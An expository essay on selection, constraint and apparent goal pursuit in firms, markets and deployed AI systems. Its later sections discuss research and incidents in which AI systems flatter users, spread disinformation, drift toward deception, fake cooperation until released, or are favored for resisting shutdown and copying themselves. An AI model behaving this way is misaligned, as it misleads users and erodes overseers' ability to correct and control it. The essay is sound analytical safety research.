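| Thermostat | Corrects it, using the heater | Does nothing new | Does nothing |
| Firm with a fixed rule | Responds if the rule covers it | Continues until it runs out of money | Does nothing |
| Firm that searches after losses | Responds if its current rule covers it | Tries changes until one works | Does nothing |
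| Firm that plans | Responds | Works out a change | Can change before it loses money |

The firm that searches after losses is like the satisficing firms in Winter's 1971 model. It passes the test because it finds a new route, but nobody there has to foresee what a change will do. Passing is therefore good evidence for the behavior claim but weaker evidence for the process claim.

How a firm reaches the new route is better evidence of whether it is pursuing a goal. If only one of 20 possible changes restores profit, a firm that tries them in random order needs 10.5 attempts on average. An owner who understands why her customers left might need one or two, and she might buy the van before the road closes.

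The answer also depends on which unit one follows. Dosi and colleagues found that most productivity growth in manufacturing came from changes within firms, which suggests that firms do adapt. But selection can also happen inside a firm. A chain that opens shops in random places and closes those that lose money will adjust to a new road, even if no shop moves and nobody at head office understands how the road affects traffic.

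### Constraint without selection

The average behavior of a population can look purposeful even if no member has a purpose and selection has removed nobody. Constraints can produce this pattern because they limit what any member can do, whereas selection changes who is in the population.

Gary Becker's argument in his 1962 paper *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* relies on constraint. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, describe its two kinds of irrational consumer. Impulsive consumers pick at random from what they can afford, and inert consumers keep buying what they bought before for as long as they can afford it. Becker showed that both kinds, on average, buy less of a good when its price goes up.

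Suppose many impulsive shoppers each have 10 to spend on apples and loaves of bread, which cost 1 each. Each shopper divides the full 10 between them at random, so the average basket is 5 apples and 5 loaves. The price of apples then rises to 2, and each shopper gets an extra 5, just enough to keep buying the old average basket. The new average is 3.75 apples and 7.5 loaves. Shoppers as a group have responded to the price, but 37.5% of them buy more apples than before.

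Inert shoppers respond because some can no longer afford their old basket. For example, a basket of 8 apples and 2 loaves now costs 18, which is more than those who used to buy it can spend. Shoppers who bought more than 5 apples used to buy 7.5 on average, which is now the most anyone can afford.

The average can pass a formal test of rationality that individuals fail. A shopper violates the weak axiom of revealed preference if she chooses one basket when she could have had a second, and then chooses the second when she could have had the first. Peck (2006) notes in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* that, with two goods, the average choices of Becker's random consumers satisfy this axiom. In the example, about one shopper in six violates it. The other five pass by luck, so one consistent pair of choices is weak evidence that a person is rational. *Becker random behavior and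 the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used random choice as an alternative to the rational model.

Becker concluded that households behave "as if" they were irrational as well as "as if" they were rational. In a passage quoted by the blog Fresh Economic Thinking, he said the main evidence for the rational description "can equally well justify the second", meaning the irrational one. This holds for the direction in which purchases change but not for the size of the change. Shoppers who see little difference between apples and bread would give up apples almost entirely if the price of apples doubled, while the random shoppers would cut back by a quarter.

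The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not eliminated rationality. According to Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Kirzner pointed out that Becker's consumers take prices as given. Kirzner thought that setting those prices required people who revise plans that fail.

### Random traders in an auction

In 1993 Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder published an experiment in which random traders set the prices themselves. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recalls that it grew out of a course on program trading he designed after the 1987 stock market crash. His students wrote trading programs and wanted to compete against one of his. He and Gode wrote a single line of code that named random prices, and the market worked so well that they spent months looking for a bug.

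The market was a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can name prices at any time and a trade takes place as soon as a buyer's bid meets a seller's ask. Each of the 12 traders was either a buyer or a seller. Buyers knew what each unit was worth to them and sellers knew what each unit would cost them, but nobody knew anyone else's figures.

According to Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, Gode and Sunder compared three kinds of trader under five patterns of supply and demand:

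- Graduate business students traded for 4 minutes at a time.
- "Unconstrained" programs named random whole numbers from 1 to 200.
- "Constrained" programs also named random prices, but never one that would cause a loss. A buyer with a value of 80 would never bid more than 80.

They measured efficiency as the traders' gains from trade divided by the largest possible gains. The students and the constrained programs both reached about 99%. The unconstrained programs did worse, and their prices did not settle down. Sunder stresses that the constrained programs involved "no maximization, no memory, no learning, no natural selection, and no arbitrage".

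A simpler auction shows why random bidding wastes so little. One buyer values an item at 100, a large crowd values it at 50 each, and the seller has no costs and accepts the highest bid. Each buyer bids a random amount up to their own value. The best bid from the crowd will be close to 50, so the first buyer wins about half the time, and the average gain is 75 out of a possible 100. The average gain rises to about 91 if the crowd values the item at 90, because the gain is only 10 lower when the first buyer loses, and also if the crowd values it at 10, because she then usually wins.

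If the crowd's value is a fraction b of the first buyer's, efficiency is 1 − b + b², which is at least 75%. Sunder reports the same lower bound for an auction in which bids are binding and higher bids take priority. This bound rises to 81% if sellers also name prices and the auction collects all offers before matching them. None of the bidders weighs the price against the chance of winning, so the efficiency comes from the auction's rules.

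### What the programs couldn't do

Gode and Sunder treated the rule against losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat reply that a market can stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have, but not from bidding more than the item is worth to her, because nobody running the market knows what it is worth to her. Refusing losses is therefore a feature of the traders, and the programs without it did worse.

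This objection is right, and Sunder himself now says he assumes that traders "have the judgment to avoid losses". But a program can refuse losses without coming close to maximizing profit, so high efficiency remains poor evidence of maximizing.

The programs also needed many attempts. If a buyer values an item at 100, a seller has no costs, and each names one random price between 0 and 100, they trade half the time. Over five rounds with new prices each time, the chance of a trade rises to 97%. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* finds that if traders can't keep drawing new prices, avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the market efficient.

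The programs did less well on prices than on efficiency. In Gjerstad and Shachat's comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with constrained programs and 1.70 with people. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the programs' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not roughly symmetrical.

Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, came close to running the changed-conditions test. They first explained why random traders' prices seem to converge. Suppose six buyers have values from 140 to 65, and six sellers have costs from 30 to 55. The first trade could happen at almost any price from 30 to 140. But buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade early and drop out. If only the buyer with a value of 65 and the seller with a cost of 55 are left, they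 have to trade between 55 and 65, near the equilibrium price.

Brewer and colleagues removed this effect by immediately passing each used value or cost to another trader, so trading did not deplete supply or demand. Each of the three experiments had sixteen students, who were not told that values and costs were being reused. In the first stretch of trading, the average price fell from 81 in the first hundred trades to 63 in the last 93, and the variance fell from 85.5 to 6.5. When the experimenters changed the values and costs without warning, prices moved toward the new equilibrium.

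The random programs made about 1.5 million trades in each environment, and their prices never converged, remaining as scattered as at the start. Their average price was nevertheless close to one version of the equilibrium price, which Brewer and colleagues found puzzling. So even here, that equilibrium price roughly described the population's average, though not individual trades.

People evidently contributed something that the random-trading programs lacked, but it may not have been planning. Gjerstad and Shachat describe a program that uses past bids and asks to estimate how likely an offer is to succeed, then makes the offer with the highest expected gain. Its prices varied about as little as people's. Cliff and Bruten's programs adjusted a profit margin after each bid, ask or trade, and Ladley reports that their prices converged in some markets where random traders' prices did not.

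### Explaining behavior from outside

The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued in 1994 that a rational-choice explanation doesn't have to describe anybody's thinking (summarized in Protevi 2016, *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*). They don't deny that people have beliefs and desires. But where a situation leaves people little choice, an economist can work out their interests from the position they occupy. People with different motives would do much the same thing in the same position.

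Their examples include firms under competition, political parties, and peasants so close to starvation that they have to avoid risk. They think rational choice theory works best under such severe constraints, and that it is a mistake to infer a general psychology from its success there. This fits the evidence on firms fairly well. A bakery with tight margins can't do much except keep its costs down, but the town monopolist has room to follow her habits, so we need to know them to predict what she will do.

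Selection and constraint have different effects once the pressure stops, although Satz and Ferejohn treat them as similar outside pressures. Suppose the government insures peasants against crop failure. Peasants who avoided risky crops only because they were poor could start planting them at once. But if the reckless families were ruined years ago and the remaining families are cautious by habit, those who remain may keep planting safe crops for a generation.

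In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes predicting a thing's behavior by working out what it ought to believe and want, then assuming it will act rationally. He thinks that anything whose behavior can be predicted reliably and in detail this way has beliefs and desires, so he would not look for a further, hidden fact about whether a firm really has a goal. A lectern doesn't qualify, because saying that it wants to stay where it is adds nothing to what we could already predict. A thermostat barely qualifies, and Dennett sees no sharp line between it and a person.

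On this view, the changed-conditions test shows under which conditions treating a firm as a profit seeker predicts its behavior. For a firm with a fixed markup, the prediction works only until its customers become more or less sensitive to price. After that, the economist has to predict from the markup rule itself.

Dennett's view makes the process claim hard to separate from the behavior claim. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that the behavior can occur without the process, using the example of an imaginary machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a vast table. A firm with a stored response to every situation would pass any test of its behavior without planning. No real firm could store that many responses, so a firm that copes with many situations new to it probably contains somebody who works out what to do.

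In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha argues that biologists are justified in treating an evolved organism as an agent only if its traits have a unity of purpose, meaning that they all contribute to the same overall goal. If parts of the organism evolved to work against each other, no single goal describes the whole organism. Firms often lack this unity. In the town monopolist's original market, profit is highest at 4 units and revenue at 5. If she pays a sales manager by revenue and a production manager by profit, the sales manager will push for 5 units and the production manager for 4. The firm may settle on either output, or the managers may keep disagreeing.

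Okasha is more skeptical of treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses the best design. The same doubt applies to saying that a market "chooses" efficient firms. In Blume and Easley's pottery example, selection could leave only the wasteful firms in business.

### Whether selection favors planning

Firms that act without striving toward a goal may not last, because selection could favor firms that plan. Suppose a firm with a fixed rule grows by 10% in years when the rule suits conditions and shrinks by 10% in years when it doesn't. A rival employs people to study the market and plan. It grows by 8% every year, since planning reduces its growth by 2 percentage points in good years but prevents it from shrinking in bad ones.

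| Share of years that don't suit the fixed rule | Which firm grows faster | Years until it has 90% of their combined capital, from an equal start |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed rule | About 120 |
| 9% | Neither | – |
| 20% | Planner | About 100 |

In a market that never changes, planning is a wasted expense. Once conditions go against the rule in more than about one year in eleven, a firm that plans does better than one that follows the rule. Selection could therefore start among firms whose managers don't aim at profit and end with firms whose managers aim almost entirely at profit. Goldfarb and Xiao's telephone study is some evidence for this.

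Firms can also cope with change without planning. The trading programs that learned needed only a small adjustment rule to keep prices steady. If the same few conditions keep recurring, a fixed rule covering them all does as well as a plan and takes less effort. If nobody can foresee the change, as Alchian thought was common, a planner may be wrong as often as anyone else. Planning has the clearest advantage when conditions are new but still understandable, like the road closure.

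Even where selection favors planners, it doesn't determine their goals. Suppose three bakery owners all plan well, but one wants profit, one wants the largest bakery in town, and one wants to be admired. While the town is growing, each may do best by opening new shops, and selection favors all three equally. If the town then shrinks, the first owner closes shops that lose money, the second keeps them open, and the third may spend the firm's savings on a grand new building.

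## How selection could act on deployed AI systems

Some researchers have applied the selection argument to deployed AI systems. They ask whether competition could favor systems that behave in ways that keep them in use, even if nobody designed them to and the systems don't have that goal.

A company might offer two versions of a chatbot for personal advice. Through an accident in how the company built it, one version tends to end conversations by asking about the user's plans for the next day. Users come back to report how the day went, and fewer of them cancel. The company looks at the cancellation figures, drops the other version and bases its next chatbot on this one. Asking about the next day is survival-favoring behavior, because it led the company to keep and copy the chatbot. This can happen even if nothing inside the chatbot represents cancellation or replacement.

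In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry contrasts evolutionary arguments like this with the more familiar argument from instrumental convergence. On that argument, a sufficiently intelligent system will protect itself whatever its goal is, because it can't reach the goal once someone switches it off. Instrumental convergence requires a system that pursues goals and can work out what would stop it, while the selection argument requires only that people keep some systems and drop others, and that later systems resemble the ones they kept.

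### What varies, what selects and what carries traits forward

A deployed AI system has several parts that people can change separately. One is the model, a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. The operator, whoever runs the system, adds written instructions and perhaps a persona with a name and a manner. A system that carries out long tasks as an agent also has a design that determines its tools and memory. Two systems built on the same model can therefore behave quite differently.

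| Who selects | What they choose among | How a trait carries forward |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Versions of a model | They build the next version from the same weights, or train it on the earlier version's outputs |
| Customers | Competing products and personas | They keep using one, and rival developers imitate it |
| Operators | Instructions, tools and agent designs | They copy whatever worked to new agents |

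Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will easily meet the conditions for selection. Even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors, because developers reuse successful architectures, data and training environments. This resemblance is heredity in a minimal sense, but it doesn't determine which traits will persist, which depends partly on how they are copied. An operator can copy instructions exactly. Reused weights probably carry many traits, including some that nobody has noticed. A rival imitating a popular chatbot can copy only what it observes, just as a shop can copy another shop's price without learning the rule behind it.

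Market selection can increase a deployed model's share of users without changing the model, whereas in training a developer changes the model's parameters before release, for example by strengthening whatever led to highly rated answers. The two processes can affect each other, since training produces the variants that customers choose among, and developers can use customers' conversations to train the next model.

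### Keeping 92% of users or 90%

Suppose two variants of an assistant start with equal numbers of users. The first has a trait that makes people slightly less likely to leave, so it keeps 92% of its users each month. The second keeps 90%. After n months, the first variant's share of the remaining users is

0.92ⁿ / (0.92ⁿ + 0.90ⁿ)

After 36 months this is about 69%. If each variant started with 1,000 users, about 50 still use the first and 23 the second.

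Suppose the developer replaces both variants after six months with successors that lack the trait. By then the first variant has only about 53% of the remaining users, and selection can no longer favor the trait because neither successor has it. If the trait appears again by accident in one of two later variants that start with equal shares of users, that variant will again reach only about 53% before the next replacement.

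The result also depends on how new users choose between the variants. If equal numbers join each variant every month, and nobody replaces either variant, the first variant's share settles at about 56%. If new users instead choose each variant in proportion to its existing users, that share keeps rising toward 100%.

Real successors will probably inherit some traits and lose others. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which makes no reference to biology and splits the change in a trait into two parts:

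change in the average of z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is 1 for a product with the trait and 0 for one without it, w is the fraction of its users that a product keeps until its replacement arrives, and w̄ is the average of w. The change Δz is a successor's value of z minus its predecessor's. All averages weight each product by its share of users. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is that of imperfect inheritance.

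Suppose many such products compete, half of all users have one with the trait, and developers replace every product after six months. Selection adds 3.3 percentage points to the trait's share over those six months. If developers lose the trait in one in ten replacements, imperfect inheritance removes 5.3 points. The share then falls with each replacement until the two effects balance, at about 19%.

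If developers lose the trait often enough, it disappears completely, even though customers still favor it. The rate of loss at which this happens depends on how long each product stays in use.

| Months between replacements | The trait disappears if developers lose it in more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% of replacements |
| 6 | 12% of replacements |
| 12 | 23% of replacements |
| 24 | 41% of replacements |

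These limits assume that no successor gains the trait by accident. They also apply if developers remove the trait on purpose, so developers who dislike it don't have to detect it every time.

Hendrycks expects AI systems to evolve very quickly because the number of generations matters more than elapsed time, and AI generations could be extremely short. In this example, however, faster replacement makes it harder for the trait to spread, because customers take months to reveal such a small preference and each replacement is another chance to lose the trait. Short generations help selection when each generation is also tested again. For example, an operator might run thousands of agents overnight and copy the most profitable ones in the morning.

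### Why competition might favor selfish systems

Hendrycks argues that competition will favor selfish AI systems. By "selfish" he means behavior that, intentionally or not, helps a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others. He compares a system that is easy to switch off with one that a company has built into its daily operations. The company is more likely to switch off the first, so the second lasts longer.

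This example is convincing, and old payroll software probably survives in some companies for the same reason. Customers who foresee the problem may refuse to buy such a system, but that might not be enough to keep it from spreading. Suppose 60 new customers a month choose an assistant that is easy to leave, and it keeps 92% of its customers each month. Only 40 a month choose one that is hard to leave, but it keeps 95%. The first assistant eventually levels off at 750 customers and the second at 800.

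In another of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. He expects the agents with the weaker rule to do better in general because they have more options. Their advantage depends on enforcement. If breaking a law earns a company 5 and getting caught costs it 100, breaking the law pays only when the chance of getting caught is below 5%.

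Hendrycks also argues that competition has already eroded safety. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves and that nobody fully understands. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that competition favors selfishness, because developers chose these systems for their performance, and a system can perform well without resisting replacement.

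The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied a related argument to whole economies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction, although no single person or machine is the cause. In these stories, automated companies trade more and more with one another, until their network can operate without input from outside companies. In a passage quoted in Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group*, Critch describes such processes as "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts of the process".

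Suppose ten factories, each run by an AI system, draw water from the same river. One system is careful and uses less water, which raises its factory's costs. Buyers switch to the other nine factories, which then use more water, so making the careful system even more careful wouldn't help the river.

The factory example works mainly through constraint rather than selection, so the process can continue even if systems are replaced quickly and inherit nothing from their predecessors. Doubts about heredity therefore weaken Critch's argument less than Hendrycks's. But competition to produce more doesn't by itself explain why production would harm people. A fully automated company could be as efficient as its rivals and still spend its profits as its shareholders wish. The danger is greater when production harms something that no company owns, like the river. A limit on everyone's water use would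 then protect the river more than better intentions in any one factory.

### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI systems can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and a dog that attacks people is unlikely to have puppies. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this definition AI systems have so far been domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

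A domesticated AI system isn't necessarily safe. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems went "feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money, then after many generations they might well fight for resources and resist attempts to switch them off.

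They add that AI developers borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems in large steps, whereas organisms inherit mostly from their parents and change gradually. This mixes the lines of descent, which they think weakens natural selection. The point about large steps is a good one, since a redesign can easily lose a trait, but the point about borrowing is weaker because imitation can also spread a trait faster. If every rival copies a popular chatbot's habit of asking about tomorrow, the habit can survive even if the company that started it fails.

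Markets might still produce dangerous systems that no company wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made flying safer, because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and governments regulate them. The comparison works best for AI failures that customers can see, as they can a plane crash. But people may not notice that a chatbot has made them dependent on it, and those who do may like it.

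People can also spread a trait through their choices without choosing the trait itself. Darwin described an intermediate case, "unconscious selection", in which breeders change a population by favoring certain animals without planning the result. Similarly, a company that keeps whichever chatbot has the fewest cancellations may not know which traits it is favoring. Foresight protects people from a trait only if the company looks for the trait and is willing to lose some customers by removing it.

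### The argument in 2026

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral systems, but they are much more worried that breeder scenarios could turn into ecosystem scenarios.

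One of their objections, which Boudry quotes, is that domestication assumes central control. Anyone can download, copy and modify the weights of many models, so hobbyists, customers and competitors all take part in selection. Even if the developer selects for docility, a later operator may select for the ability to hold attention or evade filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners bred crops and dogs without a central plan, and their different tastes made the animals diverge. He compares AI systems bred to hold attention with cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive, and blames the harm on people seeking profit.

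Boudry is right that different tastes make systems less likely to all end up alike. But operators may all want to keep their customers, even if they disagree about everything else, and that would push selection in one direction. The comparison with cigarettes is also a large concession. If companies can breed a product that people find hard to quit, selection can favor a system's survival at its users' expense, whoever is to blame.

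Müller and colleagues also objected that farmers select animals for traits such as fur color or milk, which don't affect how easily humans can control them, whereas developers will select AI systems for cognitive ability, which does. Boudry replied that chess computers have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability in one area doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape. But a chess computer can only choose moves, so the example is less reassuring about agents that can write software and use the internet.

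*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong because developers can judge complex systems only by their behavior. Tests may miss rare failures. If a system fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, a developer who tests it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. At a million uses a day, the system would fail about 100 times daily. The paper adds that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, which could open the way to uncontrolled evolution.

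Boudry answered again in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), conceding that judging systems by their behavior carries some risk, but noting that breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. However, a breeder usually has time to correct a mistake with a dog, whereas a developer can release a model to millions of users before anyone discovers the problem.

Both sides support banning the release of self-replicating AI agents. Most real cases may fall between breeding and blind selection, and Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't act on the distinction without measurable thresholds. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, from the same year, presents a mathematical model in which AI systems inherit tendencies toward aligned or self-directed actions and don't reason about survival. The model leaves out selection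 by the organizations that develop and deploy AI, so it doesn't settle which kind of selection dominates.

### Whether selection favors obedience

Boudry thinks that current selection strongly favors obedience, because companies, regulators and consumers all want helpful and cooperative systems. If so, obedience helps a system survive. A company is more likely to buy more copies of an agent that stops when told to than of one that argues. Selection can therefore make systems easier to switch off.

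This may be the best reason to doubt that competition will generally produce selfish systems. Its weakness is that selectors reward whatever looks to them like obedience. Boudry himself describes current systems as sometimes sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear. Hendrycks lists appearing useful as a trait that could spread alongside being useful, especially when users know less than the system and can't check its answers.

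Obeying one person can also conflict with obeying another. A user may want an assistant to keep helping with something its developer has forbidden. Selection favors the assistant that refuses if the developer decides which systems survive, but it may favor the one that agrees if users can download the model and share modified copies.

Selection for a harmless trait can also have side effects. If customers prefer short answers, developers may end up with systems that leave out warnings, even though nobody wanted fewer warnings. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) found a related effect, in which charging agents for the length of their output also made them less accurate.

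Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, since its propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. He quotes Eric Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), which says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". This describes training fairly well, but companies also keep or withdraw whole products. If flattering falsehoods reduce cancellations, and the company bases its next model on the one with the fewest cancellations, then the model's propagation does depend on those falsehoods, though the model doesn't need a stake in the outcome in any ordinary sense.

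### What selection reveals about motives

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris try to infer an AI system's motivations from how developers selected it. They use "cognitive pattern" to mean anything inside a model that influences its behavior, such as a motive or a habit. They expect a model to have the patterns that make it behave in ways that get those patterns selected.

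Their main example of selection is reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever led to rewarded behavior. Heredity is much stronger in this training than in a market, because most of the model stays the same from one update to the next. Selection can also act at every update, while in a market it can take months for customers to cancel.

But several motives can lead to the same rewarded behavior. Suppose three models all give excellent answers in training. One is disposed to help users, one to get high scores, and one to get itself released so that it can pursue some other aim later. Their answers give the developer no reason to prefer any of them. After release, the second might exploit a mistake in how a customer measures its work, and the third might stop cooperating once it has enough freedom. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*,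 stresses that models that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different results in deployment.

A developer who selects for obedience may get a model that values obedience or one that obeys for another reason. Foresight helps if the developer can design tests in which these motives lead to different behavior, but it helps less if the model can recognize the tests. Mallen and Shlegeris also consider which motives training is likely to produce, since selection doesn't favor one motive over another when both earn the same reward.

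The follow-up post says that an AI system may change its motives by reflecting on them, an important influence that the original model left out. A system that has learned to give helpful answers might reason about why it does so and arrive at a principle that nobody rewarded. A reader's comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that continued learning after release would make motives even harder to predict. If customers' reactions keep changing the system's parameters, its motives a year after release may differ from the ones the developer tested.

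## Evidence on selection and survival-favoring behavior in AI systems

The evidence so far covers parts of the selection process separately: variation among AI systems, heredity from one model to the next, selection by users or developers, and the resulting behavior. Nobody appears to have followed a survival-favoring trait through several generations of deployed systems and shown that customers' choices made it spread.

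### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

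Users' approval also led OpenAI to release the update. A small number of users tried it and seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead even though some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. None of the tests before release specifically measured flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

This is good evidence of selection by approval and of the behavior it can produce. It is weak evidence about heredity, because OpenAI went back to an earlier version instead of building on the flattering one. It also doesn't show that flattery keeps customers, because a thumbs-up rates one answer and customers decide over weeks or months whether to stay. In its first statement about the update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

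Flattery can also drive people away. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed the flattery and stopped turning to chatbots for emotional matters. Without knowing how many people leave and how many stay, we can't tell whether customers' choices would make flattery more or less common.

### Training models to win customers and votes

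El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied selection by approval under controlled conditions. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by another AI model, chose between them. They then trained the model on the winning message. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table compares models from this version with the originals.

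| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Harmful content measured | Original | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented products | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented products | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
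| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behavior also rose in both models. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gains in approval weren't limited to simulated audiences.

Training a model on whatever an audience prefers can therefore change it in ways nobody asked for. It is less clear that the audience preferred the harmful messages. After training, Qwen misrepresented products about 40% more often but won only slightly more sales contests, and Llama's disinformation fell while its posts became more popular. Settling this would require comparing how often honest and dishonest messages from the same model won.

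The experiment has variation, selection and strong heredity, but only in training, where no customer leaves and no product disappears. *Evolving Deception* (2026) is even further from market selection. Its agents competed for contracts and rewrote their own strategies, and they drifted toward deception even where honest strategies could succeed. Because the agents changed their own behavior, deception could spread without anything removing the honest ones.

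### GPT-4o's removal and return

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users who had grown attached to the older model's manner complained, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The company also made GPT-5 friendlier. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

Users' attachment kept GPT-4o in service for about six months longer, which is direct evidence of selection acting on a whole product. This didn't require any goal or action on GPT-4o's part. The change to GPT-5 also suggests a kind of heredity, in which a developer gives the new model something that users miss about the old one.

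One case can't show which trait made the difference, though. Some users probably liked GPT-4o's warmth, while others had built their work around it or resented losing the choice. The second removal shows that attached users can delay a replacement even if they can't prevent it.

### What passes from one model to the next

Developers often train a new model on the output of an existing one, a practice called distillation. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that the student can pick up even traits that aren't visible in the teacher's output. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method. For example, the experimenters told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student on those numbers, and the student sometimes named cats as its favorite animal.

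This evidence of heredity is worrying because a developer who deleted every visible example of a bad trait might still pass it on. But Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when teacher and student came from different base models, so it may matter little when a company trains a model on a rival's output. The later paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If that is right, the effect may not occur when developers retrain a whole model.

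A language model trained on another model's output inherits only part of its ordinary abilities. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) trained a new model from scratch on the output of a small existing one. After about two billion fragments of text, the new model had recovered roughly a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Copying a model's weights passes on everything but creates no variation for selection to act on.

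Hintze also observed selection among tiny language models whose copying errors were inherited. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies of their parent rose from 5.5% to 92%, so a trait that favors survival spread among models that have no aims. In a separate experiment, a model carried 100 stored facts that had no effect on which copies survived, and after 300 generations 26 of the facts had changed. A safety habit that nobody tests for might fade in a similar way. However, these models can do almost nothing except copy themselves, and Hintze considers competing lineages of large models still far off.

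### A market in which agents go bankrupt

The simulated market built by Pilgrim and colleagues comes closest to a full test. Each run had 20 agents that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents worked on the same arithmetic problem. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. In one market it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, and in the other it paid 1 for each token (a fragment of text) it wrote.

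When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it and received a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors. In a third, neutral condition, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random each round and chose at random whose instructions to copy. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
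|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% and 94% | 312 and 443 |
| Charges for length | 37% and 10% | 309 and 160 |
| Neutral | 38% and 67% | 310 and 383 |

The agents didn't know how they earned money, received no feedback and had no memory, so none could have been trying to avoid bankruptcy. The change came from which instructions survived. Where agents paid for length, the surviving instructions included phrases like "You are a silent calculator". In eight of those ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

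Accuracy also seemed to rise in the neutral condition. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but the model that reworded the instructions may also have tended to make them more thorough. Some of the rise to 94% may therefore have nothing to do with selection. The fall to 10% is more convincing evidence of selection because it goes against any such tendency.

The two markets also differ on Alchian's test of realized positive profit. In the market with fines, an agent broke even if 80% of its answers were right, so the final population was profitable on average. In the market that charged for length, agents were still losing about 60 a round at the end. At that rate a new agent goes bankrupt in 17 rounds, while one that writes 309 tokens lasts only five. Selection there favored the agents that lost money most slowly.

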